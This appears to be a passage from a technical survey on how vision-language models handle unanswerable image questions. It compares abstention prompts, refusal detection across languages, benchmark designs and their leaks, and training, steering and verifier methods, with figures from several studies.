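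Even those four answers don't show that a language rule helps. The strict prompt combined several rules, including one requiring a single-letter reply "in English", and the validation questions were also in English. These were ordinary exam questions with correct answers, so the test did not measure whether the model declines unanswerable questions.

### "Cannot be found" in a Spanish conversation

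The language clause conflicts with the refusal phrase. Suppose a Spanish speaker photographs the front of a packet and asks, "¿Cuánto sodio tiene este producto?" The specimen prompt tells the model to answer in Spanish, but also to reply "cannot be found" if the photo doesn't show the answer. Suppose the developer's software also searches each reply for that English phrase.

| Possible reply | In Spanish? | Uses the refusal phrase? | How the software treats it |
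|---|---|---|---|
| "cannot be found" | No | Yes | As a refusal |
| "No se puede encontrar" (a translation of the phrase) | Yes | No | As an answer |
| "La tabla nutricional no aparece en la foto" (the nutrition table isn't in the photo) | Yes | No | As an answer |
| "No se puede encontrar (cannot be found)" | Partly | Yes | As a refusal |
| "480 mg" (invented) | Yes | No | As an answer |

The software treats the two Spanish refusals the same way as the invented figure. An app that stores sodium values might save "No se puede encontrar" as one of them instead of asking the user to turn the packet over. The first reply works for the software, but a user who doesn't know English may not understand it.

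The conflict is easy to miss in testing because it affects refusals far more than answers. A brief answer such as "480 mg" is the same in both languages. Spanish speakers might use the app for weeks and first see English when they photograph the wrong side of a packet and the model declines to answer.

Misread refusals also distort the developer's statistics. If the model declines 60 of 100 unanswerable Spanish questions, but 45 of those refusals are in Spanish, the software counts only the other 15 and reports an unanswerable accuracy of 15% instead of 60%. The developer might then strengthen the abstention clause, which could cause over-refusal in a model that had been declining at a reasonable rate.

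Adding Spanish phrases to the search helps only a little. Spanish has many ways to say that something isn't visible, and the same words can appear in an answer. For example, "No se encuentra sodio en este producto" means the product contains no sodium, but software that searches for "no se encuentra" would count this answer as a refusal. The developer would also need a new list of phrases for every language.

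### Separating the signal from the message

The conflict arises because one piece of text has to inform both the software and the user. The prompt can ask for two:

> Return two fields, "status" and "message". The status must be exactly "answered" or "not_found", whatever the language of the question. Write the message in the language of the question. If the photo does not show the answer, set the status to "not_found" and use the message to say what is missing.

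For the Spanish question, the status would be "not_found" and the message might be "Esta es la parte delantera del paquete. El sodio suele figurar en la parte de atrás" ("This is the front of the package. Sodium is usually listed on the back"). The software detects refusals from the status alone and displays only the message, so the language clause no longer affects detection.

The model could still translate the status as "no_encontrado", so the software should treat any unexpected value as an error. The two fields can also contradict each other, for instance if a reply has the status "answered" and a message that the table isn't visible. A developer can look for such cases by reading a sample of replies in each language.

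The order of the fields may matter too, because a model that writes the status first commits to it before explaining it. Mousi and colleagues compared prompts that asked for the answer first with prompts that asked for the reasons first. They conclude that reasoning first "consistently increases" hallucination, but in their figures it did so for only three of the four models. In dialect, reasoning first raised Fanar-Oryx's hallucination rate from 11% to 39% and lowered Gemma-3-27B's from 31% to 24%. The models were making true-or-false judgments, so these results don't settle which order is better for a status field, but they are a good reason to try both with the model in question.

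## Which missing evidence models notice, and what the tests leave unclear

Most of the scores so far group all unanswerable questions together. A photo of the wrong side of a packet, a thumb over the nutrition table and a misprinted figure can each make the sodium question unanswerable, but a model might notice one of these problems and miss the others.

Researchers have made questions unanswerable in many ways. *TUBench* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses ten, across photos, geometry diagrams, tables and screenshots of code. Its photo part is UVQA, the set of yes-or-no questions on which most of the abstention prompts described earlier failed. The table gives an example of each main kind of problem.

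| Problem | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Absent object | A question about a tunnel, asked of a photo of a bridge | UNK-VQA |
| Hidden detail | Do all five people at a ribbon-cutting wear black shoes? Three pairs are out of sight. | TUBench |
| Illegible detail | Are any of the books in a cabinet novels? The titles are too small to read. | TUBench |
| Detail outside the frame | Does a building have fewer than five floors? The photo cuts it off at the third. | TUBench |
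| Removed page | A count that depends on two pages of a paper, one missing and the other cut in half | MM-AQA |
| Contradictory evidence | What colour is a layer in a diagram? A note says that a later revision shows it in grey. | MM-AQA |
| Question outside the document's scope | Netflix's operating leases in 2031, where the original question asked about 2015 | MM-AQA |
| No correct option | The packet says 480 mg, and the options are 120, 250 and 900 mg. | MM-UPD (packet version) |

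The specimen prompt's abstention clause, which begins "If the answer is not there", suits most of these cases. But it gives no instruction for the contradictory note, where the diagram and the note give different answers.

### What Claude Sonnet 4.5 noticed in MM-AQA

Madhusudhan and colleagues published a breakdown by type for one setup, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 reasoning step by step under the extreme abstain clause. All the questions in this table are unanswerable.

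| Questions | What the researchers did | Number | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Hid, masked or blurred the evidence | 354 | 86.4% |
| | Corrupted or erased figures, or merged table columns | 196 | 71.4% |
| | Moved the question outside the document's scope | 54 | 64.8% |
| | Added a contradictory note | 85 | 37.6% |
| Science and engineering | Rewrote the question so that the image couldn't answer it | 65 | 78.5% |
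| | Made the question ambiguous or self-contradictory | 48 | 45.8% |
| | Darkened, blurred or striped the image | 60 | 43.3% |
| | Masked or cropped part of the image | 80 | 26.2% |

The researchers attribute the pattern to what they call structural explicitness. They argue that a model declines when the input makes the gap obvious, as with a missing page or a question about something that doesn't exist. When the evidence is present but damaged or disputed, the model tries to recover an answer from it. This explanation fits the highest and lowest document scores well, but it fits several details less well.

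The masks on the science images were obvious. One method covered at least 70% of an image with 20 black rectangles. Madhusudhan and colleagues argue that the surviving fragments encourage the model to answer, but it answered much less often when documents were similarly damaged. In another run, which counted confidence ratings of 4 or lower as refusals, Sonnet declined 85.6% of the questions about document pages with random black masks and 96.4% of those about blurred figures. Only the science questions came with answer options, which may have encouraged guessing. Textbook knowledge of anatomy may also make the name of a masked structure easier to guess than a number from a company's accounts.

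The question about 2031 is also hard to reconcile with the explanation. A report containing figures for 2015 can't give those for 2031, yet Sonnet answered about a third of the questions in that category. The category may mix different kinds of questions, though, because one part of the paper's appendix includes in it questions with false rows added to a table, while another part counts those rows as corrupted evidence.

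The low score for contradictory notes may partly reflect good behaviour. In the published example, the diagram is intact and the question asks for the colour "according to Fig. 10". A model that ignores the note and reports the colour in the diagram is following an image-only clause, but the test counts any answer as a failure. The researchers report that the model usually gets confused and answers wrongly in such cases, but the 37.6% score doesn't separate wrong answers from right ones.

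Sonnet declined almost none of the science questions without the extreme abstain clause, so the clause accounts for nearly all the refusals in the lower half of the table. Those refusals were three times as common for rewritten questions as for masked images. Madhusudhan and colleagues acknowledge that a model can spot a rewritten question from its text alone. For example, one rewritten problem about a sliding ladder is more than twice as long as the original and mentions a second image, although only one accompanies it. Sonnet declined about 34% of the 140 questions with damaged images, compared with 47% of the whole science set.

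The mix of types also affects the comparison between subjects. More than half of the unanswerable document questions are of the easiest type. Sonnet scores 27 points higher on documents than on science, but the gap would shrink to about 17 points if every type had equal weight.

### Partly visible evidence

Models show a similar weakness on TUBench's photo questions, which use unedited photos. People wrote the questions about ordinary, cluttered scenes, and the models could reply "Yes", "No" or "Unanswerable". The table gives the share of unanswerable questions that each model recognised.

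| Why the photo doesn't settle the question | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Something hides the detail | 50.0% | 58.8% | 55.9% | 50.0% |
| The detail is outside the frame | 58.6% | 58.6% | 51.7% | 36.2% |
| The detail is too small or unclear | 86.9% | 67.2% | 67.2% | 73.8% |
| Sizes or positions are indeterminate | 83.3% | 83.3% | 66.7% | 58.3% |
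| Nothing in the photo indicates the answer | 80.0% | 80.0% | 82.3% | 87.1% |

The models did worst when part of the relevant object was visible, as with the building whose upper floors were out of the frame. The row on sizes and positions seems to cover only 12 questions, so its figures are rough.

These models are now old, but He and Chen found large differences between kinds of question in newer ones. When simply asked the questions in VAD-R, GPT-5.4-mini declined 1.6% of the unanswerable counting questions and 41.7% of those about position. For Qwen3.6-27B, the figures were 12.7% and 70.8%. Counting may be especially difficult because a model can always count the visible objects and report that number, even if others are hidden. A user who photographs half of a nutrition table and asks how many vitamins it lists could get a confident undercount.

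In contrast, an unrelated photo is easy to reject. A test by He and colleagues replaced the photos for 50 of TUBench's unanswerable questions. GPT-4o recognised 60% as unanswerable with the original photos, 88% with similar scenes that lacked some of the objects mentioned, and 98% with random photos. The mismatched images in MM-UPD resemble the random photos, so success on them is weak evidence that a model will notice when a photo of the right object, such as the front of a packet, lacks the answer. Ahmed and colleagues found that open models often answered questions about wrong images, but their tests did not offer "Unanswerable" as a reply.

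A model that handles photos well can also fail when a different kind of information is missing. To make geometry problems unanswerable, He and colleagues deleted a necessary condition from the text and checked that the diagram didn't supply it. GPT-4 Turbo's F1 score for flagging unanswerable questions was 77.6% on photos and 5.6% on geometry. He and Chen tested the newer Qwen3-VL-Plus, which scored 50.0% on photos and 10.1% on geometry.

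*VisionTrap* tests models on clear pictures of things that can't exist. Its 1,500 questions concern fused animals and objects, surreal scenes and fictional characters. One asks what a robotic horse consumes to keep its machinery running. A better photo wouldn't help, because there is no fact to find. But some questions, such as how Zeus generates electricity, have reasonable answers within a story, and a user who asks one probably wants that answer. These results are more relevant to whether a model will play along with fiction than to whether it will invent a real-world fact, such as a sodium figure.

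*UNK-VQA* (2023) also covers more than missing visual evidence. Guo, Jiao and colleagues altered existing questions and photos by replacing a noun, negating the question, substituting a similar photo, masking the relevant object, or covering it with another part of the image. At least three people then judged whether each result was answerable and, if not, why. *Visual Dependence Does Not Imply Answerability* (2026) gives the reasons for 5,000 of the dataset's unanswerable questions. The image lacked important information in only 22.6% of cases. In 34.9% the question was hard to understand, in 23.4% it required further knowledge, and in 19.2% it had several plausible answers. A low score on UNK-VQA may therefore mean that a model answers badly worded questions, which isn't necessarily a fault in an image assistant.

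### Questions that give themselves away

Some benchmarks contain clues to which questions are unanswerable. He and Chen looked for these clues with the same kind of classifiers they used to check VAD-R, which take either the text (including any answer options) or the image. Without both, a classifier should not be able to tell whether a particular photo answers a particular question. The last column gives the score for always guessing the more common label.

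| Test | Text only | Image only | Always the same guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| MM-UPD, all questions | 90.17% | 54.37% | 53% |
| MM-UPD, correct option missing | 99.84% | 57.40% | 57% |
| MM-UPD, unsuitable options | 98.10% | 50.00% | 50% |
| MM-UPD, mismatched image | 50.01% | 74.71% | 50% |
| TUBench, photos | 77.93% | 50.13% | 50% |
| TUBench, geometry | 77.24% | 50.00% | 50% |
| TUBench, tables | 50.00% | 99.67% | 50% |
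| UNK-VQA | 54.04% | 52.59% | 54% |
| VAD-R | 48.22% | 47.56% | 50% |

Removing an option in MM-UPD leaves a clue in the text, and covering cells in TUBench's tables leaves one in the image. UNK-VQA appears to have no such clue. He and Chen highlight a score of 61.46% on its masked-object questions as a possible leak, but always guessing "unanswerable" would give the same score, because 61.46% of those questions are unanswerable.

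A clue that a trained classifier can use won't necessarily help a model that has only a prompt. The classifiers learned from labelled examples, whereas nothing in particular leads a prompted model to associate a shorter list of options with a missing answer. He et al. had already covered irrelevant cells in 168 answerable TUBench tables. The closed models they tested did about as well on these as on the originals, so covered cells alone evidently didn't make those models decline.

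The clues still limit what we can conclude when a prompt works. If someone asks about sodium and the options are red, blue and green, a model can choose "None of the above" without looking at the photo. A prompt that raises the score on such questions may only have made the model compare the options with the question, a useful skill that doesn't involve visual judgment. When the options are 120, 250 and 900 mg, a model that hasn't learned the clue must read the label to know that none is right. The separate MM-UPD scores are therefore more informative than their average, which mixes these cases.

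*Out of Sight, Not Out of Clues* (2026) describes a better test design for video. It takes the same test items and changes either the question or the video, which shows whether the model's response depends on the question or the video. A developer could do something similar with packets by asking about sodium content and net weight, pairing each question with a photo of the front and a photo of the back. If only the front shows the weight and only the back shows the sodium, each question is answerable from one photo but not the other. A model then has to use both the question and the photo to get all four combinations right.

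### How the tests count refusals

MM-AQA's phrase matching takes little compute, is repeatable, and easily catches the "I Don't Know" specified in the extreme abstain clause. Without the clause, a model may decline in words that aren't on the list of phrases, so some of the measured improvement could reflect a change in wording rather than behaviour. This effect should be small because the list is long.

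Phrase matching may also work better for some types of question. "I don't know" is a natural response to a missing page. A good response to the contradictory note is "The diagram shows one colour, but your note says grey", which contains no standard refusal, so phrase matching could count it as an answer.

*VisionTrap* uses an even narrower signal. Its prompt tells models to return the number 5 if a question is unanswerable. Some models instead chose an answer and explained that "the premise of the question is nonsensical". These responses count as failures to abstain, even though the models pointed out the problem.

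The marker also weakens *VisionTrap*'s comparison of prompts with and without answer options. The prompt without options still tells the model to "just write the option number", and the only number it gives is 5, the marker for declining. This may be why LLaVA returned 5 for nearly everything. It declined 96.7% of the unanswerable questions in that format, but also 97.2% of 1,000 ordinary questions from another dataset.

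A judge model can recognise refusals in any wording, but it needs a definition of refusal. For VAD-R, the judge decides whether a reply declines "because the image does not provide enough evidence". He and Chen used a second judge to check the content of the replies. One method for the 3B model made the right choice between answering and declining on 81.33% of questions, but only 26.00% of its replies also contained a correct answer or a correct reason for declining. On the question about the distant, blurred billboard, it declined but wrongly said that there was no billboard in the photo.

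People who checked replies by hand found the same problem in TUBench. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave both the right verdict and a correct explanation for only 44% of 50 unanswerable questions.

### Hints and filters

Many tests include "Unanswerable" among the possible replies, as Hasanov and colleagues did with UNK-VQA in November 2026. He and Chen object that this option reveals that a question may have no answer, so the test can't measure whether the model would decline unprompted. Their criticism is fair if unprompted behaviour is what matters. But a developer who uses an abstention clause gives the same hint with every request, so a test that includes the hint may better match the conditions in the finished product.

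The format can affect scores in other ways. On 100 UNK-VQA questions, GPT-4V scored 58% when it only had to classify each question as answerable or unanswerable, 38% with four options, and 30% with free-form replies. Random guessing would score about 50% in the first format and 25% in the second, so the drop between them doesn't mean the model performed worse relative to chance.

A hint can also reveal too much. Guo and colleagues added a sentence to the unanswerable questions that gave the annotators' reason for rejecting the question and asked the model to reply "unanswerable" if it agreed. With one worked example in the prompt, the score of Otter, an early open model, rose from 10.5% to 59.6%. Because only unanswerable questions got the sentence, a model could score perfectly on them by agreeing every time. Like MM-UPD's tailored prompts, the added sentence gives help that a real system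 prompt can't.

The filtering of MM-AQA, which probably makes its scores too favourable, began before the two-model check. A vision-language model first tried to answer each altered question, and the software discarded any that the model answered with medium or high confidence. This removes questions that remained answerable, but it can also remove unanswerable questions that the model confidently got wrong, which are the failures developers most need to know about.

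Suppose researchers alter 100 questions so that all of them become unanswerable, but the filter discards 15 because a model answers them confidently. If a related model declines 60 of the remaining 85 and would have declined none of the 15, its published score is 71% but its true rate is 60%. The human check can't detect this inflation because it shows only that the surviving questions are unanswerable. The filters also discarded a different share of each question type, including 22% of the questions with corrupted document evidence, so Sonnet's 71.4% on that type may be more inflated than its other scores.

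## Instructions compared with training, checking and steering

InternVL3-8B still answered 45% of the unanswerable questions on RGQA with an effective abstention clause in its prompt. A developer who wants a lower rate can train the model to decline, steer it by adjusting its internal state while it reads the question, or use a second call to check the answer. Researchers have compared all three methods with prompts on the same tests, but they tried training and steering only on fairly small open models.

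### Fine-tuning on paired questions

Fine-tuning is further training on examples of the desired behaviour. For abstention, the examples can be pairs of questions, one answerable and one not. If the question is how much sodium a food contains, the target reply is the sodium figure when the photo shows the nutrition table and "I cannot answer" when it shows the front of the packet.

Retraining every weight in a model takes a lot of computing resources, so researchers often use LoRA (low-rank adaptation). The weights of a layer form a large grid of numbers, *W*. LoRA freezes *W* and learns two thin grids, *B* and *A*, so that the layer uses *W* + *BA*. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If the thin grids have 8 numbers on their short side, LoRA trains 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many.

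Vardi and colleagues used LoRA as a baseline for CLIP-UP, their small trained add-on that signals how well the question fits the image. The signal comes from a version of CLIP, a pair of encoders whose training gives matching images and texts similar embeddings. For a multiple-choice question, CLIP-UP works as follows:

1. It joins the question to each answer option, giving up to four short texts.
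2. It encodes the image and each text as a list of 768 numbers.
3. It multiplies the image's list by each text's list, number by number. Adding up the products would give CLIP's usual similarity score, but CLIP-UP keeps the whole list because it contains more detail.
4. A small trained layer turns the lists into a single embedding, which the language model receives along with the image and question.

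For open questions, it compares the image with the question alone. The basic version trains only the small layer. A second version also fine-tunes the model with LoRA and feeds the signal into the LoRA layers. The table compares this version's dual accuracy with that of plain LoRA and the best prompt for each model.

| Model | MM-UPD, best prompt | MM-UPD, LoRA | MM-UPD, CLIP-UP with LoRA | RGQA, abstention clause | RGQA, LoRA | RGQA, CLIP-UP with LoRA |
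|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 38.11% | 50.25% | 53.07% | 9.56% | 31.78% | 32.36% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 38.99% | 53.69% | 62.27% | 18.06% | 32.20% | 40.28% |
| InternVL3-8B | 70.44% | 71.59% | 79.22% | 35.90% | 39.84% | 42.88% |
| Ovis2-16B | 71.69% | 76.65% | 80.59% | 26.58% | 41.98% | 44.52% |

For InternVL3-8B, an instruction did almost as well as LoRA on MM-UPD and came within four points of it on RGQA. Training helped the two weaker models much more. It also helped Ovis2-16B on RGQA by avoiding most of the over-refusal that the clause caused. The model's accuracy on answerable questions was 62.58% with CLIP-UP and LoRA, compared with 29.44% with the clause.

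The MM-UPD gains may be partly due to a clue in the text of the questions. He and Chen's text-only classifier identified nearly all the questions with a missing option, and a model can learn to use the same clue during fine-tuning. CLIP-UP's training pairs included questions made unanswerable by removing an option. The method also puts a placeholder in any empty option slot, so its signal reveals how many options there are. RGQA is a better test in this respect because it has no answer options and the training questions came from a different dataset.

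Training can also cause over-refusal. The basic version of CLIP-UP lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on answerable RGQA questions from 68.40% to 39.74%. InternVL3-8B lost much less. Its accuracy using CLIP-UP with LoRA was 1.20 points lower than with the abstention clause on answerable questions and 11.82 points higher on unanswerable ones. By the break-even formula, training is better than the clause for this model if more than about 9% of questions are unanswerable.

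### An instruction made of numbers

Another experiment by Vardi and colleagues suggests that much of CLIP-UP's benefit doesn't come from comparing the image with the question. They replaced the signal with a constant, so LLaVA-1.5-7B received the same learned embedding with every question. Dual accuracy on MM-UPD was 4.87% for the original model without a hint, 45.27% with the constant embedding and 51.22% with the basic version of CLIP-UP, so the constant embedding produced 87% of the improvement.

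Such an embedding works much like an instruction, except that training sets its numbers directly, so nobody has to find the right words. It did better than this model's best written prompt, which scored 38.11%. A written instruction may therefore fall short partly because of poor wording, even when the model can already detect many of the faulty questions. The comparison covers one old model on multiple-choice questions, so it doesn't show how much current models would gain from better wording.

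### Making the model decide before it answers

Rep2Act, the training method of He and Chen, makes the model choose between answering and declining before it writes anything else. The model's first output is a decision token, "A" for answerable or "U" for unanswerable. It then writes its reasoning and a final reply that should match the decision. The training adds up four losses:

- The ordinary language-model loss trains the model to reproduce a reference response.
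- A routing loss trains a small classifier to predict answerability from the model's later hidden states, where the earlier analysis had found that information.
- A margin loss penalises the model unless the correct letter's score is at least 1 point above the other letter's. If the correct letter is "U" and its score is only 0.4 points higher, the loss is 0.6.
- A contrastive loss makes the reference response more likely after the correct letter than after the wrong one. This discourages the model from choosing "U" and then inventing a sodium figure anyway.

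When the trained 3B model receives a question, the software averages the classifier's probability with the probability from the model's letter scores. It then inserts the winning letter, and the model continues writing after it.

He and Chen trained on 1,226 VAD-R questions and 3,406 examples from other datasets. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-VL-3B on the 300 test questions.

| Method | Answerable questions attempted | Unanswerable questions declined | Correct decisions |
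|---|---|---|---|
| No training, direct answering | 100.0% | 13.3% | 56.67% |
| No training, asked only to judge answerability | 81.3% | 68.0% | 74.7% |
| Fine-tuning on short answers and short refusals | 98.0% | 28.0% | 63.0% |
| Fine-tuning on detailed answers and explained refusals | 92.0% | 63.3% | 77.7% |
| Rep2Act | 86.7% | 86.0% | 86.33% |

The large gain from 56.67% to 86.33% is measured against a model that received no instruction about declining. When asked to judge each question, the same untrained model made the correct decision 74.7% of the time, nearly as often as the better of the two ordinary fine-tuning methods. For the 7B model, the judgment prompt scored 83.4% and Rep2Act scored 88.67%. An untrained GPT-5.4-mini scored 89.7% with the judgment prompt, so choosing a stronger model can help as much as training a weaker one. However, a judgment doesn't answer the user's question,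 so an app would need a second call or a prompt that asks for both a judgment and an answer.

In the two ordinary fine-tuning rows, training on the refusal "I cannot answer" barely taught the model to decline, while training on refusals that explained what was missing worked far better.

Most of the gain disappeared on other tests. When the model answered questions directly, Rep2Act raised the share of correct decisions from 53.27% to 56.84% on TUBench and from 50.64% to 55.38% on UNK-VQA. TUBench's own prompt offers "Unanswerable" as a reply. With that prompt, the untrained model scored 71.4% on the benchmark's photo questions and Rep2Act scored 68.2%. The difference could be due to chance, but training didn't improve on the prompt there. Rep2Act did much better on TUBench's code, geometry and table questions, where the untrained model had rarely recognised unanswerable ones.

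Training had little effect on accuracy on ordinary image questions, which changed by no more than 0.64 points on three standard benchmarks for either model. He and Chen switched off the classifier's contribution for those tests.

### Adjusting features linked to abstention

Steering changes a model's hidden states while it runs, without changing its weights. Hasanov and colleagues' method, Dr. No, uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large set. For LLaVA-1.6 Mistral 7B, the set has 32,768 features per layer, each corresponding to a direction in the hidden state.

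The researchers made 25,000 multiple-choice questions, 20,000 of them unanswerable. They kept only those that the model handled correctly, then looked for features that were more active when it declined and features that were more active when it answered. For a new question, Dr. No adds the directions of the top three abstention features to the hidden states and subtracts those of the top three answering features. It does this during the prefill, before the model starts to write.

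To limit over-refusal, a gate sets the steering strength according to how active the abstention features already are. Under its formula, a question gets 88% of full strength if its abstention signal matches the average for the unanswerable examples, and 12% if it matches the average for the answerable ones.

The comparison included an abstention prompt, the system prompt mentioned earlier for its ban on guessing. Contrary to the earlier description, this prompt also allows the model to decline. It lists reasons why a question might be unanswerable and instructs the model to respond with exactly "unanswerable" in those cases. The extra refusals it caused therefore can't be attributed to the ban alone.

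For UNK-VQA, the table gives the harmonic mean of accuracy on answerable and unanswerable questions, which is low if either accuracy is low. For MM-UPD, it gives the average dual accuracy. The method in the last row discards an answer if the model's token probabilities are too spread out.

| Method | LLaVA-1.6, UNK-VQA | LLaVA-1.6, MM-UPD | Qwen3.5-2B, UNK-VQA | Qwen3.5-2B, MM-UPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
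| No change | 35.2% | 38.4% | 19.5% | 36.8% |
| Abstention prompt | 11.5% | 46.8% | 23.7% | 46.3% |
| Dr. No | 38.7% | 44.4% | 39.6% | 53.8% |
| Dr. No and abstention prompt | 7.6% | 49.2% | 38.1% | 55.6% |
| Discarding uncertain answers | 36.7% | 48.0% | 37.1% | 55.7% |

On UNK-VQA, the same prompt reduced LLaVA's accuracy on answerable questions from 37.5% to 6.1% but had little effect on Qwen3.5-2B. Dr. No improved both models on both tests. On UNK-VQA, it raised LLaVA's accuracy on unanswerable questions from 33.2% to 50.3% but lowered its accuracy on answerable ones from 37.5% to 31.5%.

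On MM-UPD, however, the prompt alone beat steering for LLaVA. Hasanov and colleagues write that Dr. No improved on the prompt in all three parts of the benchmark, but their table shows an improvement only for mismatched images. Discarding uncertain answers, which doesn't change the models' hidden states, also beat steering on MM-UPD for both models.

The researchers also tested whether the gain depends on the wording of the refusal option, and report similar gains for three wordings. For one of them, "The image does not provide enough information", the reported harmonic means don't match the reported accuracies. The accuracies imply 38.4% without steering and 36.4% with it, but the researchers report 34.8% and 38.4%. If the accuracies are right, changing the option's wording helped LLaVA about as much as steering did, and adding steering made the result worse.

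### Checking the answer with another call

A verifier decides whether the user sees the first answer, without revising it. Madhusudhan and colleagues used a reasoner to propose an answer with a justification, and a verifier to approve the answer or replace it with "I Don't Know". They name only one model for each setup, so the verifier appears to be a second call to the same model with different instructions.

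With Claude Sonnet 4.5 on documents, the verifier raised accuracy on unanswerable questions to between 85% and 95%, depending on the prompt, but accuracy on answerable questions fell to about 46%. These figures don't show whether the verifier blocked correct answers or wrong ones, but that can be worked out from the published abstention rates. The table compares the extreme abstain clause alone with the same clause plus one verifier check.

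| Result on documents | Claude Sonnet 4.5, clause | Claude Sonnet 4.5, clause and verifier | GPT-5, clause | GPT-5, clause and verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable, answered correctly | 65% | 45% | 61% | 57% |
| Answerable, answered wrongly | 26% | 10% | 32% | 22% |
| Answerable, declined | 9% | 45% | 7% | 21% |
| Unanswerable, declined | 71% | 94% | 54% | 75% |

Claude's verifier removed about 300 wrong answers across the 1,526 questions and added about 300 needless refusals. As with an abstention clause, this trade looks better if a wrong answer does more harm than a refusal, and worse if the share of unanswerable questions is lower than the 45% in this test. GPT-5's verifier did better, removing roughly two wrong answers for every needless refusal it added.

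A verifier can also fail to help overall. With Qwen 2.5-32B-VL on the science problems, a verifier raised accuracy on unanswerable questions to 59.3% when the prompt included the clause. But the best result for this setup was −0.005 on the researchers' summary statistic, where 0 means no better than chance.

Letting the two parts exchange messages for up to three rounds, and letting the verifier ask for a revised answer, did not help overall. Claude's results on documents barely changed. GPT-5 declined 63% of the unanswerable document questions instead of 75%, and its accuracy on answerable ones rose by only two points. It may have declined less often because each request for a revision gave it another chance to produce a convincing answer.

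A single call can do better than a verifier. When Claude answered document questions under the extreme abstain clause and also rated its confidence, treating ratings of 3 or below as refusals gave 63.8% accuracy on answerable questions and 75.7% on unanswerable ones. This setup scored 0.430 on the summary statistic, compared with 0.383 for Claude's best verifier setup. On the science problems, Claude scored 0.334 with the evidence-first prompt and 0.287 with a verifier. But GPT-5 did clearly better with a verifier on those problems, scoring 0.278 compared with 0.197 for its best single call.

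Two other ways of checking did worse with Claude. Asking the model how likely its own answer was to be correct left it with only 35.1% accuracy on answerable document questions. Sampling ten answers and declining unless a majority agreed scored below chance on the science problems, identifying only 17.3% of the unanswerable questions. Madhusudhan and colleagues conclude that disagreement among the answers was not a reliable sign of missing evidence in the science problems.

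### Access and running costs

The methods differ in what a developer needs before trying them.

| Method | What it requires | Extra work per question |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Control of the prompt | A slightly longer input |
| Verifier | Control of the prompts | One more call, or up to five more with three rounds |
| Discarding uncertain answers | Token probabilities and labelled questions to set a cutoff | Very little |
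| LoRA or Rep2Act | Model weights, training examples and suitable hardware | Little or none for LoRA; a decision and written reasoning for Rep2Act |
| CLIP-UP | Model weights, training examples and a CLIP model | Encoding the image and text a second time |
| Dr. No | Model weights and a sparse autoencoder for that model | About 1% more time and 0.5 GB more memory |

Training can take little data and modest hardware. Vardi and colleagues trained the multiple-choice version of CLIP-UP on about 700 pairs of questions, using two consumer graphics cards for InternVL3-8B. Preparing good pairs still takes work because someone has to check that each unanswerable question has no answer. Dr. No also needs labelled questions for tuning, since the best layer and strength differed between UNK-VQA and MM-UPD.

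Developers who can't access a model's weights are mostly limited to instructions, confidence ratings and verifiers. Those who can should test the abstention clause again after training or steering. Vardi and colleagues evaluated CLIP-UP on MM-UPD without any instruction about declining, so their results don't show how one would affect a trained model. In Dr. No, adding the abstention prompt to steering gave LLaVA its best result on MM-UPD, but on UNK-VQA, with the same combination, it answered only 4% of the answerable questions correctly.
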